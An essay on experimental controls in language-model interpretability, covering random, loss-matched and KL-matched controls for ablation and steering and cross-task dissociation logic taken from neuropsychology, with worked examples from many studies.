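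Wilam's selection method also affected the margin. The main method scales each neuron's response by how much the neuron normally varies at that kind of position in the text. A cruder version uses one scale for all positions, so it also selects neurons whose responses are simply large at certain positions. Sets from the cruder version did more damage than the main method's sets, 0.73 nats above the random mean, so a wider margin over random sets does not prove that the selection is better.

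The spread might not settle down if the sets that cause severe damage are rare. Suppose a model breaks only if it loses three particular neurons together. A random 5% of the neurons contains all three about once in 8,000 draws. A test with 200 draws would probably miss such a set, and the standard deviation would jump when a longer run included one.

Qin and colleagues found groups of neurons like this in all 21 models they examined, with between 3 and 45 neurons in each. Removing the first few neurons left the models close to normal, but removing more made them collapse suddenly. Qin and colleagues also cite earlier work on "super weights", single parameters in the MLP blocks whose removal can be catastrophic.

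Their own random comparison masked up to 1,000 neurons out of more than a billion in each of three large models. If a model has three critical neurons, a random draw of 1,000 has about a three-in-a-million chance of including any of them, so those trials could only show how ordinary neurons behave. The critical neurons cluster in the outer layers, mostly in the matrix that writes an MLP block's output back to the residual stream. A random control drawn only from those places would be more likely to include one.

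If a candidate set of several thousand neurons happens to include the same critical group, the whole set looks important. Ablating random halves of the set would show whether the effect depends on a few members.

Long tails also make the mean plus two standard deviations a poor threshold. Aamir and Bin Adil had committed in advance to such a threshold for each head in their scan, based on that head's scores with shuffled labels. Scores run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction). The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, which was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled winners (0.821) but below the head's own threshold (0.924), so the scan failed by the criterion set in advance. Aamir and Bin Adil traced the problem to heavy tails in the shuffled scores and recommend thresholds that don't assume a particular shape. The p-value from the four-step test avoids this problem because it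 depends only on ranks.

### When random layers do more harm

One important component can reverse a comparison, as happened in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 18 use "linear" attention, which takes less compute, and 6 use full attention. Removing the 18 linear layers did less harm than removing 18 random layers. But any random 18 must include at least 12 of the linear layers, because the model has only six others, so the control overlaps heavily with the candidate set.

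The six full-attention layers allow a cleaner comparison, but the result depends on a single random draw. Removing these layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing each of five random sets of six layers raised it to an average of 41,154, about 66 times as high. One of the random sets included layer 0, the first in the network, and perplexity for that set was 204,370. The other four averaged 350. The attention layers therefore look less important than random layers when that set is included, and more important when it is excluded.

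Averaging perplexities exaggerates the problem, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss and the worst case therefore gets huge weight. Averaging the losses and converting back to perplexity would put the random sets at about 1,250 at most, twice the attention layers' figure. At least one of the five random sets did more harm than the attention layers, so a rank test gives a $p$ of at least 2/6. Five draws are too few to settle the question either way, and the paper itself urges caution about them.

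More draws would help, but a random six includes layer 0 a quarter of the time, so the average would still depend heavily on it. Those draws belong in the control if the claim is that attention layers matter less than an arbitrary layer. If the claim is about the kind of attention, layer 0 confounds the comparison, because it has a special position that no full-attention layer could have had. Nobody can replace the six with other full-attention layers, because the model has none left. Reporting the draws with and without layer 0 separately would address both claims.

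The result also reversed in Ranka and Chopra's denoising model, this time because of what was measured. In the layer where the illusion signal was strongest, zeroing the illusion channels changed the final image 9–14% less than zeroing random channels did. These figures are rough because the study used five random sets for each setting. One layer earlier, the illusion channels had a clearly larger effect than random ones on the model's internal signal.

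### Random directions

A direction in the residual stream has no parts to count, so researchers usually match length. If an intervention adds a vector to the stream, the norm-matched control adds a random vector of the same length.

Some studies match the size of the control very strictly. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses 32 random directions per case and discards the case unless their lengths match the original's to the last bit of a 16-bit number. It also includes four interventions that should change nothing, to check that the procedure itself has no effect.

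The same idea works for changes to a model's weights. As a control, *DV-Lens* (2026) picks random columns of a weight matrix with about the same norm as the targeted ones, then changes them by random updates of the same size as the real updates. The targeted changes had the intended effect 30.82% of the time on average, and the random ones 3.13%. The overall gap is large, but each of the 3,024 comparisons has only one random draw, so the experiment doesn't show how much the control would vary from draw to draw.

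Equal length guarantees less than it appears to. For a small change $\delta$ to the stream, the effect on some score $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx g \cdot \delta = \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\delta$. Norm matching equalises $\|\delta\|$ and leaves the angle to chance. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. A random vector will therefore usually have little effect on any particular score, and beating it is no great feat.

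In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors to steer models' judgements of social norms in multiple-choice questions. When they reassigned the letters to different answers, the vectors mostly kept pushing towards the old letter instead of the intended judgement. They then isolated the part of each vector that lay in the few directions to which the model's choice of letter was most sensitive. This part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect. Two vectors of the same length can therefore have very different effects, depending on how much of each lies in those directions.

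Gao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length from their main results. For the test of the sensitive part, they also used ten covariance-matched random vectors. Covariance matching makes random vectors vary more in some directions than others, as real activations do, so they should be a stricter control than vectors that could point anywhere.

Ablating a direction creates a further difficulty. The usual method subtracts whatever the stream $h$ contains along a unit vector $u$:

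$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Removing a direction $u$ from $h$ takes away a component of length $|h \cdot u|$, so removals can differ in size even when every $u$ has length 1. A random $u$ in a stream of $d$ numbers removes on average $1/d$ of the squared length of $h$, or 1/4,096 in the example above. A direction derived from real activations may remove much more. To match the two, researchers would have to compare the lengths removed.

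Two interventions that act on several tokens can also have the same total length but different lengths at individual tokens. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses separate controls for the total length and for the length at each token. As the title indicates, the choice of control affects which interventions look stronger.

Another approach is to build the control direction by the same method as the candidate, so that it resembles something the model produces. Alongside its random vectors, the *Pre-Specified* study swaps in the vector for an operation other than the one the task calls for. Aamir and Bin Adil used a direction that had failed validation. They compute each direction as the average difference between a model's activations when it gives in to the user and when it holds firm. A direction passes if it predicts the outcome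 on new questions with a score of at least 0.70 and does better than shuffled labels.

The direction for Qwen2.5-7B passed with 0.778. Ablating it cut the share of correct answers that the model reversed from 17.8% to 13.0%, a fall of 4.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). The negative control was the direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which failed with 0.632. Ablating it changed the rate by −2.1 points (interval −5.9 to +2.1). Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the ablation doesn't just disturb models in some general way.

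That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The control comes from a smaller model, which may react differently to any ablation, and its interval includes the 4.8-point fall it is meant to exclude. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error of that difference. The failed direction also carried some information about the outcome, since it had predicted it better than shuffled labels did. The result from Llama-3.1-8B is more precise. Its direction barely passed, with 0.710, and ablating it changed the rate by +1.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +4.8. This excludes a fall of 4.8 points, but again in another model. A more direct control would ablate several dozen directions that failed validation in Qwen2.5-7B and compare how much each one removes from the stream.

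## How can the overall damage be held equal?

Interventions of the same size can do very different amounts of general harm. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* matched the number of layers, yet removing random sets of six layers left perplexity 66 times as high, on average, as removing the six candidate layers did. A loss-matched control holds the harm equal and lets the size vary. The researcher enlarges or strengthens a random intervention until it makes the model as much worse at general text as the candidate removal did, then compares the two damaged models on the target task.

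### Building the control

Let $G$ be the rise in loss on general text and $T$ the drop on the target task. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, in nats per token. For a candidate set $S$ and random sets $R$, the estimate of specific loss is

$$T(S) - \mathbb{E}\big[\,T(R) \mid G(R) = G(S)\,\big]$$

There are four steps:

1. Choose general text that calls on the target skill as little as possible, and measure $G(S)$ and $T(S)$.
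2. Draw a random set and enlarge it in stages, recording $G$ and $T$ at each stage. This gives a dose-response curve.
3. Find the point on the curve where $G(R) = G(S)$, interpolating between the two nearest stages, and read off $T$.
4. Repeat with many random sets, and subtract the average $T$ from $T(S)$. The share of matched sets that do at least as much harm as $S$ gives a p-value, as in the size-matched test.

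Each random set needs its own curve because of the long tail that Wilam found. A set that includes a critical neuron may reach $G(S)$ while still small, and a curve averaged over all the sets would hide that.

In an invented example, removing 50 candidate neurons raises general loss by 0.30 nats and lowers arithmetic accuracy by 45 points. Removing 50 random neurons raises the loss by 0.01 nats and lowers accuracy by 1 point, so the size-matched excess is 44 points. Removing 2,000 random neurons raises the loss by 0.30 nats and lowers accuracy by 38 points, so the loss-matched excess is only 7 points. In practice, none of the numbers of random neurons tested is likely to raise the loss by exactly 0.30 nats. If the nearest were 1,500 neurons (0.20 nats, 27 points) and 2,500 neurons (0.40 nats, 49 points), linear interpolation between them would give the same 38 points.

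The 44 points still show that these 50 neurons matter far more for arithmetic than 50 ordinary ones do. But a model with that much general damage would have lost most of its arithmetic anyway. Whether the remaining 7 points are meaningful depends on how much the results vary across the matched random sets. If ablating those sets lowers the arithmetic score by anywhere from 30 to 50 points, a candidate set that lowers it by 45 is unremarkable.

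### A curve from a real model

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for "keystone neurons", which are highly active on every kind of prompt and whose removal destroys the model. They count each row or column of the attention and MLP matrices as a neuron, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 1.25 million. To see how many random neurons would have to be removed to do the same damage, they removed between 64 and 144,064 at random and measured perplexity and scores on four benchmarks each time.

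Removing 64 random neurons slightly improved perplexity on web text, from 11.78 to 11.66. Removing 8,576 raised perplexity to 14.86 and lowered the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 49.6% to 22.0%. Removing 43,136 raised perplexity to 142 and reduced the MATH500 score to zero. All four scores reached zero only when 144,064 neurons were removed.

Ji and colleagues compared the sets by size and by the point of total collapse, not by loss. But their figures are detailed enough to compare the sets at equal loss by interpolating on the logarithm of perplexity. The table includes another of their controls, the neurons with the largest weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

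| Neurons removed | Rise in loss (nats) | MMLU | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| 90 random | 0.00 | 70.6% | 48.6% |
| 90 with the largest weights | 0.14 | 67.6% | 29.5% |
| About 6,500 random (interpolated) | 0.14 | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| 90 keystone | 3.79 | 0% | 0% |
| About 75,000 random (interpolated) | 3.79 | 17% | 0% |

With a size-matched control, the neurons with the largest weights could be mistaken for mathematics neurons. Removing them lowers the MATH500 score by 19 points more than removing 90 random neurons does, but lowers the MMLU score by only 3 points more. Removing about 6,500 random neurons does the same general damage as removing the large-weight neurons. Compared with that control, the large-weight neurons' excess damage on MATH500 is only about 1 point, which is within the roughly 10-point variation in their score between runs. On MMLU, removing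 the random neurons did slightly more damage. The comparison is rough because the curve has only one score for each number of random neurons removed and no measure of spread, but it shows that loss matching can completely change how a result is interpreted.

The keystone neurons look much less exceptional too. A model with 75,000 random neurons removed also scores zero on MATH500. Its 17% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because its answers weren't in a usable form. This fits Ji and colleagues' claim that the whole model depends on the keystone neurons.

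Loss matching changes little when removing the candidate set does little general harm. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five arithmetic heads lowered a general score by 1.0%. Removing five random heads lowered scores on four general benchmarks by between 0.2% and 2.8%, so the general damage was already about equal without matching. On the school word problems, removing the arithmetic heads lowered the score by 40.6%, compared with 6.0% for the random heads.

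### Regression and whole curves

A researcher with many random lesions of different sizes can skip the exact match and fit a curve through all of them:

$$T(R) = f(G(R)) + \text{error}, \qquad \text{residual of } S = T(S) - f(G(S))$$

Here $f$ gives the drop on the target task that usually accompanies a given rise in general loss. In the invented example, $f(0.30)$ is 38 points and the candidate's residual is 7 points. Every lesion contributes to the estimate, and the residuals of the random lesions show how large a residual can be by chance.

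The result depends on the shape of $f$. In the Llama curve, the MATH500 score falls by 28 points over the first 0.23 nats and has reached zero by 2.5 nats, after which further damage can't lower it. A straight line fitted to the full range would badly underestimate how much mild damage lowers the score, so mildly damaging candidate sets would seem to hurt it more than general damage explains. The regression is also unreliable for a candidate set that does more general damage than any of the random lesions.

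*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) uses a similar regression for directions, in a study of models that researchers make by merging several others. It shifts the merged model's activations by a fixed distance at various angles to the direction that should help. The benefit fits a straight line,

$$D \approx a\cos\theta + b$$

with $a$ between 0.09 and 0.14 and $b$ about −0.055. The negative constant is an estimate of generic damage: a shift of that length did some harm whichever way it pointed, and only a well-aimed one did enough good to outweigh it.

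A third option is to compare whole curves of target loss against general loss. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, did this in an early study of selective pruning, an unlearning method that deletes neurons. They gave each neuron a score,

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{importance}(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{\text{importance}(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

where importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on the dataset and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the top-scoring 2% of MLP neurons, recalculated the scores to allow for backups that had become active, and repeated this for 50 steps. In one experiment the forget set was computer code and the retain set was general text. For OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, a 5% reduction in accuracy on general text went with a reduction of about 35% on code, and a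 20% reduction with one of about 80%.

A curve shows whether a method is selective at every level of damage, while a single match tests only one level. Pochinkov and Schoots drew a diagonal on their plots, where both datasets lose the same share of accuracy, and treated anything above it as selective. But if code is more fragile than prose, a method can land above the diagonal without being selective. Even random damage can fall well above it. Ablating the 8,576 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut the MMLU score by 19% and the MATH500 score by 56%. Random pruning gives a better reference curve, and Pochinkov and Schoots also ran it as a baseline. When they reversed the task, aiming to reduce performance on general text and preserve it on code, some of their methods for choosing attention neurons did worse than random choice.

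They also matched on perplexity directly. An earlier fine-tuning method had made GPT-2 Large less toxic but raised its perplexity by 0.5, so they pruned attention neurons until perplexity rose by the same amount, which meant removing 6.5% of them. Pruning reduced toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3%, while fine-tuning reduced them from 4.8% to 0.8%. Unlearning researchers often compare methods at equal utility in this way. But the experiment didn't include random pruning at the same perplexity, so it ranks the two methods without showing how much of either reduction came from generic damage.

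Interpolation is meaningless on some curves because performance collapses between one measured point and the next. In Llama 2 7B, one step of pruning, which removed 0.5% of MLP and attention neurons, left perplexity almost unchanged at 7.94. After a second step, perplexity could exceed 100,000 and MMLU accuracy fell to 0%, which Pochinkov and Schoots attribute to the loss of a few critical MLP neurons. The share of outputs above the toxicity threshold was zero both before and after the collapse, so that measure alone would not have revealed it.

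### Matching the change in the output

Matching damage is easier for directions than for sets of components, because researchers can adjust a direction's strength continuously. This may be why several of the most careful recent examples come from steering, where researchers add a direction to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. These studies mostly equalise the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from their original values.

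Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why this is fairer than equal length. Suppose the intervention adds $c$ times a direction $v$. For a small $c$, the average divergence $\kappa$ on unrelated prompts and the change in a behaviour score $s$ are roughly

$$\kappa \approx \frac{c^2}{2}\,q(v), \qquad \Delta s \approx c\,(g\cdot v) = (g\cdot v)\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{q(v)}}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of $s$, and $q(v)$, which is computed from the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the whole output changes after a small step along $v$. Once $\kappa$ is fixed, the effect depends only on how well $v$ lines up with the behaviour, relative to how much it disturbs the output in general. Matching only the vectors' lengths lets $q(v)$ vary, so the control can be a vector that barely changes the output. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes the same objection to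 matching lengths, and instead adjusts each random direction until a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, equals that of the intervention under test.

Luo and colleagues tested a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with whatever the user says. For each random direction, they searched for the $c$ that brought $\kappa$ to between 0.09 and 0.11, using only neutral prompts so that the behaviour could not influence the match. At equal KL, the steering direction moved the behaviour score by 4.23 logits on average. None of the 320 random directions moved it that far, but their 95th percentile was 2.35 logits, more than half as much.

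Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied a similar control to seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 109 steering settings, Raj drew 20 random directions and tried to adjust each to within 10% of the steering vector's KL on 48 prompts about other behaviours, succeeding for 94.7% of the directions. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the random directions averaged close to zero. That near-zero average is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions push a behaviour up about as often as down and would average near zero at almost any modest strength. The spread of the random shifts is more informative, but Raj treats comparisons with it as descriptive only, because 20 draws are too few for a proper test.

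KL counts every change in the model's predictions, including harmless ones and improvements, so it doesn't quite measure damage. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers neurons linked to particular languages, therefore uses two controls, one matched on KL and the other on the change in entropy. The entropy control tests whether making the model generally more or less certain would have the same effect.

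### Where matching goes wrong

General text may contain the skill under study. About 10% of the Pile, the general dataset that Pochinkov and Schoots used, is code. If an ablation raised the loss on code by 3 nats and left everything else unchanged, the average loss on the Pile would rise by 0.30 nats. A loss-matched control would then have to weaken the whole model enough to produce the same rise, and the comparison could subtract most of an effect that was entirely specific to code. Pochinkov and Schoots removed text labelled as coming from GitHub for this reason, and expected that a more thorough filter would separate coding ability from general ability slightly better.

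Filtering is harder for a skill that turns up in nearly every sentence, such as grammar. One alternative is to leave the answer tokens out of the match. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* tried this when comparing two ways of editing a model's features. On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the two methods differed by 0.021 logits after matching KL over the whole output and by 0.029 after matching it without the answer tokens. On 40 inputs that tested gender, matching without the answer tokens left a larger difference than no matching. If a study reports only one version of the match, part of its result may therefore be due to that choice.

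The choice of text can also affect whether an ablation looks harmful at all. When Ji and colleagues removed random neurons from the base version of Gemma 3 1B, perplexity rose from 313 to 3,069 on one collection of web text but fell from 347 to 123 on Wikipedia articles. The intact model's perplexities are suspiciously high, so there was probably a problem with how the text was fed to it. Still, a researcher who matched damage using only the Wikipedia articles would have concluded that the ablation improved the model.

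A large control set may also include some of the candidate neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it takes about 75,000 random neurons to match the overall damage from the 90 keystone neurons, and a random set of that size would contain five of the 90 on average. Part of the control's damage would then come from the neurons being tested. Excluding the candidates from the draw prevents this, but the control may still include other neurons that do the same job.

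Control directions can also overlap with the candidate. Luo and colleagues built a stricter set of controls by reconstructing the steering vector after randomly swapping which example in each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of the 320 resulting vectors had a larger effect than the real one, which missed the study's significance threshold (p = 0.016 after correction, against a limit of 0.01). But a quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four with larger effects were close to copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues point out that the p-value is still valid, but that the test didn't compare the real vector with unrelated directions. They recommend publishing the cosines alongside the result.

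Many small harms also differ from one large one, even when the total loss is the same. Removing 2,000 random neurons slightly degrades many computations, while removing 50 important ones may eliminate a single signal. Small errors everywhere could do more harm to a long calculation, and then the loss-matched excess would understate the candidate set's role. Strengthening the intervention instead of enlarging the set avoids part of this problem, but the type of damage still matters. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), the results varied by 5.3% with the choice of units when the damage was random noise, and by 23.6% when it was zeroing. Noise would give a steadier control, provided that the candidate set gets noise too.

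Finally, interventions that raise average loss equally can damage a model in quite different ways. Removing 126 keystone neurons from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity on web text from 15.74 to 19.53, or 0.22 nats, and reduced the model's scores on all four benchmarks to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a random set that raised the loss by 0.22 nats would leave the MMLU score at about 59%. The contrast is extreme, although the models differ. Compared with a loss-matched control in Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons could easily show a huge excess drop on arithmetic and an equally huge one on everything else. Matching on several kinds of text and a few benchmarks would catch some of these cases, though not all. Raj chose steering strengths that kept drops on three benchmarks within 3 points, but those settings still lowered accuracy on school word problems by an average of 10.2 points, though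 only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear.

### How often researchers use it

Studies that remove components seem to rely mostly on controls matched by size, which often impair the model much less than removing the candidate components does. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damaged 2% of each model's units to imitate language disorders. The targeted damage reduced some models to repetition, while random damage to the same share of units left conversation largely coherent. When Roll and colleagues removed one of the attention matrices from the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B-IT, the answers were about a tenth as long as after random removals of the same size. In both cases, the difference could reflect the kind of damage or just its overall severity.

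Some papers acknowledge that their controls are not matched. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares a set of directions with one random set of the same size. It acknowledges that the model uses the candidate directions much more than the random ones, and that the experiments did not include a control matched on use.

The multilingual lesion study, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, needed a loss-matched control more than most. It scored each parameter by its size multiplied by the gradients it accumulated during further training, added up the scores for English, Chinese and French, and zeroed the 1% of parameters with the highest totals. It tested how well the activations of six models predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language.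 The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%. But in Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far above the roughly 150,000 that guessing uniformly among the tokens in its vocabulary would have given.

The study offers two replies, but neither answers the objection. First, it ran a random ablation for comparison, but this controls only for the removal of parameters, not for a collapse on this scale. Second, the losses were concentrated in brain regions that process language, but the intact models predicted activity best in those regions, so any general corruption could cause the largest losses there. In its discussion, the study concedes that these replies don't settle the matter, and proposes adding "matched-performance controls" and varying the percentage of parameters removed.

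The researchers could use a smaller lesion, zeroing just enough of the shared parameters to double perplexity. They could then zero random parameters in a second copy of the model until its perplexity also doubles, and see which model predicts the brain scans worse. Matching at a perplexity of 3.8 million would be pointless, since both models would have lost language altogether.

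## What does it show if one task suffers and others do not?

In a cross-task control, the researcher removes the same components and measures the effect on different tasks, whereas random and loss-matched controls vary the components removed and keep the task fixed. If removing some heads lowers a model's arithmetic score by 40 points and its reading comprehension score by 1 point, generic damage looks like a poor explanation, because it should lower both scores. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain injuries affect the mind, have argued this way since the nineteenth century and have also found many ways the argument can fail.

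### Single and double dissociation

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a man who could hardly speak but seemed to understand what people said. When an injury takes away one ability and leaves another, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. Broca's case suggests that the injury destroyed something that speaking requires and understanding doesn't. But speaking may be harder, in which case any large enough injury would affect it first.

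In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with roughly the opposite problem, who spoke fluently but often made no sense and understood poorly. Together, the two kinds of patient form a double dissociation. The difficulty of speaking can't explain both patterns, since Wernicke's patients kept their fluency while losing comprehension.

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar contrast between language and other abilities. People whose injuries are confined to the brain's language areas can lose much of their language and still calculate, reason and work out what someone else believes. It is harder to establish whether something similar is true of language models, partly because damage lowers scores on some tests much more easily than on others.

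### Why one task can fall first

Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource and one needs more of it. As damage reduces the resource, the more demanding task fails while the other still works, even though the model has lost nothing specific to either. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this a resource artefact.

Mild damage can affect long answers much more than short ones. A model that gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time. If damage lowers the rate to 97% per step, that falls to 54%. The same damage lowers accuracy by 2 points on a one-step task and 27 points on a 20-step task.

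The reliability of the tests matters too. In 1973, Chapman and Chapman argued that artefacts clouded the findings of most of the dozens of studies published each year on whether patients had lost one mental ability more than another. If one test is more reliable than another, less able people will show a larger deficit on it, even if both abilities are equally impaired.

The reason is easy to derive. Treat a test score as the person's ability plus random error, and let the reliability $\rho$ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. If patients are $d$ standard deviations below normal in ability, then

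$$\text{deficit in standard deviations of the score} = d\sqrt{\rho}$$

Patients who are one standard deviation worse at each of two skills will therefore score 0.95 standard deviations below normal on a test with a reliability of 0.9, but only 0.63 below on a test with a reliability of 0.4.

Chapman and Chapman recommended matching the two tasks on reliability, on the shape of the distribution of scores, and on the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty. They would match the tasks using only normal subjects, so that the patients' deficits can't influence the matching. Matching average difficulty alone isn't enough, because two tests with the same average can differ in how sharply they separate good performers from bad ones. A commentary in Current Contents (1984) extends the warning to people with brain damage and to any study in which accuracy varies with the conditions,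 which would include a comparison of a model before and after ablation.

Interpretability researchers usually have one intact model rather than a population of normal subjects. They could create a population by copying the model many times and randomly damaging each copy outside the candidate set. They would choose arithmetic and reading questions on which these copies lose about the same amount of performance, and only afterwards ablate the candidate set. A larger loss on arithmetic than on reading would then be stronger evidence that the set matters specifically for arithmetic, because random damage doesn't produce that difference.

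### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

Even a perfectly uniform loss can look selective when researchers measure it as accuracy. Suppose that the probability of a right answer depends on a margin $m$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The margin is the log-odds of the right answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the invented example below, the intact model has a margin of 5 on an easy task, 1 on a medium task and −4 on a hard task. The numbers in brackets are losses in percentage points.

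| Task | Intact | Uniform damage: every margin falls by 2 | Selective damage: easy falls by 3, others by 0.5 | Severe uniform damage: every margin falls by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.3% | 95.3% (4) | 88.1% (11) | 11.9% (87) |
| Medium | 73.1% | 26.9% (46) | 62.2% (11) | 0.2% (73) |
| Hard | 1.8% | 0.2% (2) | 1.1% (1) | 0.0% (2) |

Uniform damage lowers accuracy on the medium task by 46 points and barely changes the other two. The easy task is near its ceiling, so it can lose a lot of margin before many answers change, and the hard task has almost no accuracy left to lose. A researcher who had picked components for the medium task would seem to have found a strong dissociation. With selective damage, the easy task loses six times as much margin as the medium one, but accuracy on both falls by 11 points, so the real dissociation is not visible in the scores.

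Log-probability solves half of this problem because it can keep falling after accuracy reaches zero. Huang could therefore use it for an arithmetic test that GPT-2 small always failed. But it can't rise above zero, so it hardly moves while a model still gives the right answer a probability near one. Under the mild uniform damage in the table, the log-probability of the right answer falls by 2.0 nats on the hard task, 1.0 on the medium task and only 0.04 on the easy one, while log-odds fall by 2 on all three. Log-odds or the difference in logits between the right and wrong answers is therefore a better scale when one of the tasks is near its ceiling. Generic damage to a real model may not lower every margin equally, though, so researchers still need random ablations to see what it does on whichever scale they choose.

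The table also contains a false double dissociation. Mild uniform damage hurts the medium task more than the easy one, and severe uniform damage does the reverse. Comparing the tasks after each ablation would suggest two separate mechanisms, although the two columns differ only in how severe the damage is.

Comparing the ablations on each task avoids this mistake. Suppose that performance on tasks $A$ and $B$ depends on a single resource $r$, through functions that never decrease as $r$ grows:

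$$A = f(r), \qquad B = g(r)$$

If $A$ and $B$ depend on a single shared resource, and $A$ is lower after ablation 1 than after ablation 2, then ablation 1 must have left less of the resource, so $B$ can't be higher after ablation 1. A single shared resource therefore can't explain a result where ablation 1 leaves the model worse at $A$ and ablation 2 leaves it worse at $B$, whatever the tasks' difficulty, floors and ceilings. In the table, severe damage leaves the model worse at both tasks, so there is no crossover.

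### Crossovers without separate modules

A genuine crossover rules out a single resource, but it doesn't prove that the network has a separate module for each task. Psychologists were testing this on small artificial networks in the early 1990s. Hinton and Shallice reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury. According to Roll and colleagues' summary, Plaut and Shallice then found that graded damage could produce crossed deficits in a network without separate modules.

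Chance can also produce crossovers. Suppose random ablations lower scores on tasks $A$ and $B$ by the same amount on average, but each loss varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between the losses then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Among 1,000 random ablations, about 23 will hurt $A$ at least 14 points more than $B$, and another 23 will do the reverse. A researcher who searches all 1,000 and reports the most extreme case in each direction will appear to have found a strong double dissociation.

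A dissociation therefore needs its own random control, like the one that kept Huang from claiming that the chosen heads were specific to copying. For a double dissociation, the researcher should search the random ablations for extremes in both directions, the same way they searched for candidate sets, and then repeat the measurements on fresh questions.

### A language system or a collapsed model?

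AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a language system in models with a method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and recorded every number in the residual stream after every layer. They call each number a unit, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 131,072 of them. They defined the "language network" as the 1% of units whose activity was most reliably stronger for sentences. They ablated these units in ten models. For comparison, they also ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the remaining 99%, using three random draws per model.

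The three language benchmarks were SyntaxGym, which tests grammar; BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair, so guessing scores 50%; and GLUE, a broader test of understanding. Averaged over the benchmarks and models, ablating the language units lowered scores by 28.5 points, from 73.3 to 44.8, while ablating random units lowered them by 2.4. After the language units were ablated, five of the ten models scored within 6 points of guessing on BLiMP, and Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" mostly with repetitions of "fool". After random ablations, the models generally finished the sentence as usual, though Gemma-2B replaced the lazy dog with a lazy lamb.

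These results show that the language units matter far more than random ones, but not that they are specific to language. All three benchmarks test language, and a generally broken model would also produce gibberish. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that the dissociation found in people is missing here. Without its language units, a model can't understand its input, so it can't do any task given in words.

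That failure doesn't prove general collapse either, because a text-only model that had lost only its language would also fail a word problem. Milder damage and tasks with fewer words would make a fairer test. Ablating only 0.25% of the units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its scores by 1.8 points on SyntaxGym, 4.9 on BLiMP and 7.8 on GLUE, so the model could still read. A researcher could give that model sums written without words and compare its log-odds with those of a model in which random ablations had harmed language equally. The language units are less active on equations than on sentences, which gives some reason to expect performance on such sums to hold up better.

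The benchmark scores also show that a model starting near the floor has less room to fall. Four of the ten models scored below 50 on GLUE before the ablation, and removing their language units lowered their scores by 3 to 10 points. The five models that started above 59 lost 16 to 30. GPT-2 Large started at only 45 on GLUE, so its loss of 5 points there and 37 on SyntaxGym is not clear evidence of a dissociation between understanding and grammar.

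In a second experiment, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that support demanding thought in general, by comparing activity on hard and easy sums. They expected that ablating these units would do more harm on harder problems from a multiple-choice version of MATH, and counted Phi-3.5-Mini among three models with this pattern. Phi-3.5-Mini lost more percentage points on the easiest problems (14.0) than on the hardest (4.6). But each question had four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the model had started at only 31.9% on the hardest problems. It lost 51% of its margin above guessing on the easiest problems and 66% on the hardest, so the choice of scale reverses the result. Another model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, scored 24.75% before any ablation, so it was already at about the guessing rate and no experiment could have shown a loss.

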